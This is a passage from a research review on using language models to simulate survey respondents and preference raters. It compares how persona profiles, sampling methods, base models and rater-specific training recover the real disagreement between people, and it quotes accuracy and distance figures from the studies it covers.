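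The earth mover's distance shrinks when either the average answer or the spread of answers gets closer to that of real respondents, so these gains don't prove that the stories restored disagreement. A story also has to fit the person. When the team attached respondents' demographics to randomly chosen stories, Llama's distance on the first survey was 0.270, worse than with a short biography.

Later work made the stories longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) generates them as interviews with several questions and has a model check them for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026), a public platform for running such surveys, takes its interview questions from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans about their lives.

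### Two hours with a real person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 real Americans the same project's questions. An AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each participant.

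| Profile | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Short description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Transcript and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the first two profiles added almost nothing. Park and colleagues also measured how varied the simulated answers were and how they fitted together:

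| Measure | Demographic details | Transcript and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Earth mover's distance from real answers | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The average squared difference between two people's answers is twice the variance. By that measure, simulated users with demographic profiles differed about half as much as real people (0.70² is 0.49), and those with the fullest profiles about three quarters as much (0.87² is 0.76).

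Some of the remaining shortfall may reflect noise in people's answers, which a simulation needn't reproduce. On questions with ordered answers, participants' first and second answers correlated at 0.76, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the human variance was unstable. But simulated answers contain noise too, so their spread alone doesn't show how much real disagreement the profiles recovered.

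Comparing simulated users with the model's default gives stronger evidence of real change. For 200 participants, the team also ran the model with no information about the person to get its default answers. Simulated users with demographic profiles matched the default on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. With the fullest profiles, they matched the default on 64% and the real person on 73%.

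Randomly deleting 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the gain over using demographic details. Summarising the transcript in bullet points gave 68.7%, so the facts mattered far more than the person's way of speaking.

The interviews helped partly because they covered similar topics to the survey. Park and colleagues removed questions that substantially overlapped, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. In the economic games, where participants divided real money, richer profiles did not improve accuracy.

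### Why 500 answers helped less

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1 digital twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants with the participants themselves in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods.

| Profile | Accuracy, with partial credit | Correlation with real people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
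| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The simulated answers with full profiles varied less than the human ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the model's default answers, given without a profile (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1), than to the real people's answers (0.252). Peng and colleagues conclude that the default still strongly influences the answers. The lower variation supports this better than the distances do, because people's answers also change when they are asked again. In Twin-2K-500, repeated answers differed from earlier ones by about 0.18, though on different questions. Even a perfect copy of a person might therefore be about as far from that person's recorded answers as these simulated users were from the default.

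*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why accuracy hardly moved. Predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone can score well without using any information about them. On the new studies, this method scored 76.9 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 with full profiles scored 75.8.

To remove this advantage, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real and the simulated answers, then measured how much of the remaining variation the two sets shared. The shared portion was 0.10% with no profile, 2.19% with demographic details and 4.44% with the full profile. Each addition helped, but the simulated answers still lacked most of the differences between people.

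Noise in people's answers doesn't explain the low figure. Using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variation around the average answer is stable: 6.4 points come from people's general tendency to answer high or low, and 54.8 from their reactions to particular questions. Simulated users recovered only about a tenth of the variation from these reactions, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Preference pairs shown in random order have no high or low answer, so nearly all the disagreement worth simulating there comes from people's reactions to particular pairs.

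The profiles contained more information than the model used. A simple regression on the same records, trained on other participants' answers to each question, reached 9.00%, compared with 4.44% for GPT-4.1. The regression had an advantage because GPT-4.1 was not given anyone's answers to the target questions.

The profile's relevance to the question also mattered. On ten questions about support for policies, simulated users recovered 13.4 points of the variation that comes from reactions to particular questions. On 29 other questions they recovered only 0.4 points, although real people's reactions varied about as much. Relevance probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Park and colleagues, who tested mainly social attitudes with profiles that contained much related material. Their newer model may also explain some of it.

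Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built profiles from Dutch panel members' earlier survey answers and tested them on the same people's later answers. The profiles brought the distribution of simulated answers closer to the real one, especially on stable values, but they predicted individuals poorly and failed to reproduce how people's answers related to one another. They did worst on subjective questions and rare answers, where missing disagreement matters most.

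### Amazon shoppers in one preference space

A person's past choices in the same domain should be the most relevant detail. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) tests this with about 268,000 people who had reviewed products on Amazon. It uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each reviewer's position in a space of preferences. It then places simulated users in the same space by having them react to a set of products and converting their words into ratings, the approach Maier and colleagues used with shoppers.

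Building simulated users' profiles from real reviewers' histories, instead of using free-form profiles, cut FPD, a measure of the distance between the simulated and real populations, about thirtyfold. The simulated users also ranked products well, with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. But coverage, the share of real people with a simulated person close to them, was only 4.6% to 9.4%. Simulated users in the same group were also much more alike than matched real users, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.56 to 0.68. The pattern held for two open-weight models and four sets of products.

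All of these results can be true together. Suppose a single number describes taste, and real shoppers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Simulated users with free-form profiles have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Real histories move their average to 0 but leave the standard deviation at 0.1. A common measure of distance between two such groups adds the squared gap between their averages to the squared gap between their standard deviations:

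| Simulated users | Gap in averages, squared | Gap in standard deviations, squared | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form profiles | 25 | 0.81 | 25.81 |
| Profiles from real histories | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The distance falls by a factor of 32, even though the simulated users are exactly as alike as before. Any distance dominated by the gap between averages would behave this way, though FPD may work differently.

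Nearly all of these simulated users fall between −0.3 and 0.3, compared with about 24% of the real shoppers. If taste has two independent dimensions like this, only about 6% of real shoppers fall within that range on both. Coverage can therefore stay low even when the average is exactly right.

Simulated users don't need individual tastes to rank products accurately either. If 78% of shoppers prefer the same product in a typical pair, simulated users who all choose it will score 78%, within the range the study reports.

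The coverage figures need some caution because coverage depends on the relative size of the two groups. If 5,000 simulated users were compared with all 268,000 reviewers, and coverage used each reviewer's five nearest neighbours, even a perfect simulation would cover only about 9% of the reviewers. The similarity figures are better evidence, since a group's size doesn't affect the average similarity between its members. They could still exaggerate the gap if the real users' positions reflect the different products they happened to review, while the simulated users all reacted to the same set.

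### Distances inside the model

More detail might even make profiles more alike. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They built profiles from age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each model answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes in the role of each profiled person. The team averaged the model's last-layer activations over these answers to get one list of numbers per profile, then calculated the average straight-line distance between every pair of lists.

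| Profile | Qwen-72B, base | Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.2-90B, base | Llama-3.2-90B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 9.13 | 14.38 | 8.23 | 14.19 |
| Plus education | 7.13 | 7.55 | 7.11 | 7.89 |
| Plus decision style | 6.89 | 6.33 | 6.78 | 7.17 |
| Plus background | 5.97 | 5.90 | 5.82 | 6.43 |

For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the distance fell by 59%, mostly because of adding education. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because a figure caption gives 5.41 instead of 5.90 for the richest profiles. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the pattern persona manifold collapse and argue that instruction tuning makes it worse, since the base version's distance fell by only 35%. But the two versions ended at almost the same distance, and the tuned model's fell more because it started with the simplest profiles more widely separated.

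The distance between two profiles inside the model doesn't reliably predict whether their answers will differ, because the choice may depend on only a few of the internal differences. Suppose each profile has two internal numbers, and the model chooses answer A when the second is positive and B otherwise. Profiles at (0, 0.1) and (14, 0.1) are 14 apart but get the same answer, while profiles at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) are only 0.2 apart but get different answers.

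Averaging could also account for part of the fall in distance. If a model's internal state were an average of independent contributions from each attribute, going from two attributes to five would cut the typical distance by about 37%, even if the model had encoded every attribute.

### What the behavioural tests add

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether groups that disagree in reality disagree in simulation. They used people's ratings of website designs, a collection of moral dilemmas, and the survey questions in OpinionQA. In each dataset, they took pairs of demographic groups with very different answers and correlated the real distance between the groups with the simulated distance. The correlations ranged from −0.37 for GPT-4o on websites to 0.30 for a small Qwen base model on OpinionQA.

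These correlations are low, but the design would lower them even for a good simulation. The team kept only pairs with strong disagreement, which leaves little variation to correlate. Combining up to four attributes can also produce small groups, whose answers may differ widely by chance. The test also doesn't compare short profiles with long ones, so it can't show that adding detail reduces disagreement.

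A second test did compare them, by having simulated audiences predict whether marketing emails and brands' social media posts would attract high or low engagement. On emails, audiences described only by age and gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 58.6% for detailed customer profiles and 50% for the model alone. On posts, the simple audiences were right 61% to 62% of the time and the detailed ones 47% to 54%. But the detailed profiles described a brand's ideal customers, so the two audiences differed in who they represented as well as in detail. The team also averaged each audience's predictions, which hides any disagreement within it.

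In their most useful test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues varied only the length of the profiles, describing the same attributes in anything from 12 to 2,050 tokens. They found no trend in internal distance or accuracy. Profiles of 15 and 1,570 tokens both predicted engagement correctly 63.7% of the time, while one of 1,080 tokens managed 53.8%. Expanding moral profiles by more than 1,000 tokens changed their agreement with human judgments by at most 0.04 on a scale where the best profile scored 0.82. This is good evidence that more words about the same attributes don't help. Their evidence that more attributes make simulated people behave more alike is weaker, because none of these tests measured how often the simulated people disagree as attributes are added.

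### Which details helped

The gains came mainly from information about the same topic as the question, such as answers to related survey items or an interview covering the same part of a person's life. Demographic details gave a small improvement over no profile. Real purchase histories corrected the average but left the simulated shoppers too alike. Invented life stories helped one base model slightly and another inconsistently.

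Longer profiles mostly didn't help. In Peng and colleagues' study, a summary of about 13,000 characters did about as well as the full record of 128,000. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also reports no consistent gain from richer profiles, and a summary worked best for GPT-5.4 before statistical correction. People's writing is harder to recover than their opinions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), richer profiles usually brought simulated texts closer in meaning to human ones, but their style still varied less.

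Evidence on chatbot preferences is thin. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, distilled short biographies from real posts on the social network Bluesky. The biographies were more diverse than invented profiles, and training on them gave better film, book and news recommendations in 13 of 15 comparisons. They did not improve predictions of PRISM participants' preferences, which the team attributes to forcing the biographies into PRISM's fixed categories.

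For preference pairs, a person's past choices between chatbot answers are the closest equivalent of a related survey answer. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so a developer could put 50 of them in the profile and test the simulated user on the rest. If the held-out pairs are too similar to those in the profile, the simulated users may split into the exaggerated camps that Suchecki and Florès found on obedience. The method also requires real raters for every profile, which removes much of the saving from simulating users. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

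## Can other models, sampling or training restore disagreement?

Better profiles recover only part of the missing disagreement, so researchers have also changed how a model gives its answers, which models they use and what they train them on. Most of these changes make a panel's answers vary more. It is harder to show that a simulated user would still differ from the others if asked again, and that the differences resemble those between real people.

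### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature flattens the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the odds of a choice become their square root. If one profile chooses answer A 90% of the time and another chooses it 99% of the time, the first profile's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 and the second's fall from 99:1 to about 10:1. The profiles now choose A 75% and 91% of the time.

Total disagreement between the two profiles rises from 10.8% to 29.6%. After the noise correction, the real difference rises only from 0.8 to 2.5 points, so nearly all the added disagreement is noise. Raising the temperature much further would push both profiles towards choosing A 50% of the time and erase the real difference too. Accuracy also falls. If A is the right answer to a factual question, the second profile is now wrong 9% of the time instead of 1%.

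Flattening a model's answer probabilities helps when the model is far too confident. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models answer as members of groups such as Democrats or women and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the group's real ones. Adjusting the temperature of the raw probabilities cut this share from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4 and from 0.455 to 0.296 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3 70B.

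Dividing the votes evenly among all the options would have scored 0.363, better than GPT-4's raw probabilities. Flattening alone could only have brought GPT-4 to that level, so its better score after flattening shows that its probabilities contained some information about which answers were more popular.

Sampling the same profile repeatedly gives a better estimate of the model's probabilities but doesn't change them. A profile that picks A 99% of the time will pick B about once in a hundred runs. *PRISM* (2026), a training-method paper unrelated to the rater dataset of the same name, reports that models with further training tend to produce the same outputs when sampled repeatedly.

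### Asking for the whole distribution

A model can also state how a group would divide. Meister and colleagues first tested this with a biased coin. They told the model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, but the probabilities it gave to heads and tails were far from those in the prompt. It did much better when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

Surveys and book ratings gave a similar result. The test used 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from international surveys, and 346 people's ratings of how likely they were to read each of 235 books. The table shows the average distance from the real answers; lower is better.

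| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Stated percentages did best for every model. Part of their lead over the 30 answers comes from the small sample, because even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would be 0.115 away from it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated percentages because of these results.

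The models are now old, and the test also showed how much they relied on stereotypes. Of the Democrats they simulated, 13% were "very unlikely" to read a given book, compared with 33% of real Democrats. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced this gap and improved every model except GPT-3.5, but it requires survey data. Meister and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to guess the groups' answers to the American questions and the book ratings. GPT-4 came closer to the real answers than the crowdworkers did (a distance of 0.204 against 0.250), but the team points out that nobody would base a survey on people's guesses about others.

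Stated percentages have another weakness for preference pairs. Suppose the model states that 70% of retired nurses prefer answer A, and a developer uses the stated split for each pair to draw votes for ten simulated nurses. The vote totals could be right on every pair, but, as with Kumagae and Kaneko's frequency tables, no nurse would have consistent tastes from one pair to the next.

A related method asks for several texts with probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, prompt the model for five responses and the probability of each, and one version of the prompt admits only responses with a probability below 0.10. They trace the lack of variety partly to the human raters, who they argue tend to prefer familiar text. If the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \log p_0(y)$ for text that the earlier model found probable, the ideal result of preference training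 becomes

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit and $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good, the earlier model wrote the first 60% of the time, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exponent is 6, and the trained model writes the first answer 92% of the time.

The team checked for such a bonus by comparing 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. This fits the theory, but probable text may also be clearer, so the preference may not be simply a bias towards the familiar.

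Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary prompting, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. In a simulated conversation about giving to charity, it also brought donation amounts much closer to those of real people.

Asking a model to state probabilities may not be what makes its answers more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for answers with probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers in one prompt. When the models could give up to 100 answers, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's score for the range of answers from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised a small Llama model's score from 92.4% to 93.8%. This was a question-answering test, so it doesn't show what would happen with simulated people.

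For preference data, verbalized sampling may be more useful for writing the answers than for judging them, because answers that differ more give users more to disagree about.

### Simulating with base models

Kang and colleagues call base models persona mixture models, because such a model learned from the writing of many people and can continue a conversation as any of them:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\,p(z \mid c)\,dz$$

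Here $u$ is the next message, $c$ is the conversation so far and $z$ is everything unrecorded about the speaker, such as mood and beliefs. The less the conversation reveals about the speaker, the more kinds of people the model may simulate.

Simulated user messages from base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE when compared with real users' messages in three collections of conversations. MAUVE reaches 1 when two collections of text are indistinguishable. The instruction-tuned versions of the same models scored substantially lower.

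The instruction-tuned models also used their profiles unnaturally. In a travel-planning task, each simulated user had a list of private preferences. When the assistant first asked how they were, the real user and the base model said they were fine, but the tuned model added that it wanted places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. Tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

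None of this shows whether base models would disagree realistically about which answer is better. The formula also suggests that if a profile lists only a few traits, asking the question twice may be like asking two different people who fit it. The noise correction would then treat differences between people as one person's inconsistency. Kang and colleagues recommend giving the model a long life story so that it keeps answering as the same person.

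Base models can go off topic and write harmful text, and they over-represent the kinds of people who write on the web. To reduce the first two problems, Kang and colleagues have a base model write several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned supervisor pick one without editing it. This "tandem" kept nearly all of the base model's variety.

For preference pairs, the same arrangement could undo the benefit of using a base model. If the base model's candidates are "A" and "B" and the instruction-tuned supervisor picks the more fitting one, the supervisor is choosing the answer. A safer supervisor would reject only unusable replies, such as those that name neither answer.

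### Generating profiles for spread

Developers can also choose profiles because they produce different answers. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) searches for a program that writes the profiles. Given a short description such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", the program first decides where each person falls on a few relevant scales, such as budget, and then expands those positions into a profile.

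The team searched for a good program with AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the best-scoring versions. Each candidate program created 25 simulated people per questionnaire, Gemma 3 27B answered as each of them, and six measures of spread determined the score. The search ran for 500 rounds. On ten new questionnaires, the simulated people from the best program covered 82% of the space of possible answers, compared with 73% for profiles from Nvidia's Nemotron collection and 65% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to maximise diversity.

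The team then compared 100 profiles from each method with 1,000 real people on the Big Five personality test, which the search had not used. The table shows how much of the human distribution each set of profiles covered and what share of the profiles fell within the human range.

| Profiles | Human distribution reached | Within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 62.9% | 98% |
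| Claude's diversity program | 54.1% | 100% |
| Nemotron | 51.5% | 100% |
| Names only | 28.1% | 100% |

The gain over Nemotron is modest, and it put two profiles in a hundred outside the human range. These percentages are not comparable with Xiao and colleagues' coverage figures, which came from a different sample and many more profiles. Three model judges rated 93% to 99% of the evolved profiles realistic, but the judges may share the simulating model's biases about what a plausible person is like.

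Much of the spread may come from writing the answers into the profiles. If the program gives someone a tight budget and the questionnaire then includes questions about money, a varied panel shows mainly that Gemma follows instructions. Suchecki and Florès found the same problem with obedience. The personality test is better evidence because the search did not optimise for it.

Spread-out profiles also get the proportions wrong by design. Suppose 5% of real people want very short answers, but 25% of the profiles on a spread-out panel do. To match the real share, a developer would have to give each of those profiles' votes a fifth of its weight. Paglieri and colleagues suggest resampling the panel to match a target population, but that requires knowing the real share, which means asking real people.

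The search took about 25 million Gemma calls over three days, but a developer needs to run it only once. The same program also produced well-spread panels with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 27B. The team did not test preference pairs.

### Training on each rater's past labels

A developer with real raters can train a model to imitate each one. Orlikowski and colleagues did this with the rater numbers described earlier, which improved predictions far more than demographic details did. Adding demographic details to a rater's number made no substantial difference, so the details gave the model no useful information beyond what it had learned from that person's labels.

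The team also checked whether the trained models reproduced disagreement. They split the texts at the median level of disagreement and measured the earth mover's distance between the predicted and real ratings. The rater's number reduced this distance most on divisive texts. On four of the five tasks, all except offensiveness, these models reproduced the spread of ratings almost as well for texts with more disagreement as for those with less.

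Random errors can't produce gains like these, so the model had learned lasting differences between the raters, although some of these may be habits in using the scale. For raters the model had not seen in training, numbers and demographic details gave a negligible improvement at most.

The approach therefore can't create new users, but it can predict how existing raters would judge new answers. It needs fairly little data from each person. The model trained on about 30 to 35 labels per rater in four of the tasks and 244 in the fifth, safety. The typical Community Alignment annotator made enough comparisons for a developer to try the method on preference pairs.

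### Panels of different models

A developer can ask many models instead of giving one model many profiles. For preference data, this helps only if the models differ in taste. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts from 21 judges without profiles on 50,013 preference pairs from 17 public sources. Each judge also compared the two answers in each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness, with the answers shown in both orders.

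Pairs of judges agreed on the better answer 74% of the time. If the order of the answers is random, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 between their choices, so by the earlier formula the 21 judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. Part of this agreement is justified, since one answer is sometimes plainly better.

In their analysis of why judges disagreed, Cao and colleagues excluded two judges whose attribute comparisons depended heavily on the order of the answers. When two of the remaining 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home exercise plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific.

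The team then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Estimates from two halves of the same judge's data had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Since each judge's weights were stable, the disagreement between judges seems to come from differences in taste rather than unreliable judging.

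However, some of the disagreement is error. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of comparisons. In the rest, if one answer really is more accurate, one of the judges must be wrong. The 85.9% figure is also inflated because it includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

We also don't know whether the models' preferences resemble people's. The only human comparison involved seven raters and 23 selected cases. A panel could disagree as often as people do and still have no member that prefers a religious answer, for example. The same uncertainty applies to the mixtures of reward models that Zollo and colleagues used to create varied users.

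Adjusting attribute weights may bring in real tastes. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to a dataset's labels, average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer could fit separate weights for each rater. But in tests with 64 labels per dataset, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.2 points, and the gains levelled off only at 128 to 256 labels, more than most raters provide.

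### The remedies compared

An empty cell means that the studies did not measure the effect.

| Remedy | Variety of answers | Lasting differences between simulated people | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Closer to people's for two of three models | | Surveys and book ratings, older models | More wrong verdicts where one answer is right |
| Stated percentages | Closer to people's | | Surveys and book ratings, older models | No consistent individuals, and the best results need real answers |
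| Verbalized sampling | 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in creative writing | | Mostly writing tasks, with mixed results on questions | Quality falls if one prompt asks for too many answers |
| Base models | Messages nearly indistinguishable from people's as a collection | | Conversations, seven pairs of models | Off-topic or harmful text |
| Profiles generated for spread | Reached 63% of the human distribution, against 52% for Nemotron | | Personality test | 2% outside the human range, and real data needed to correct the proportions |
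| Training on raters' labels | Closer to people's, especially on divisive texts | Yes for known raters, almost none for new ones | Five rating tasks | About 30 or more labels from every rater |
| Panels of different models | Two judges agree on 74% of pairs | Yes between models, but no profiles | 50,013 preference pairs | Some disagreement is error, and developers must run many models |
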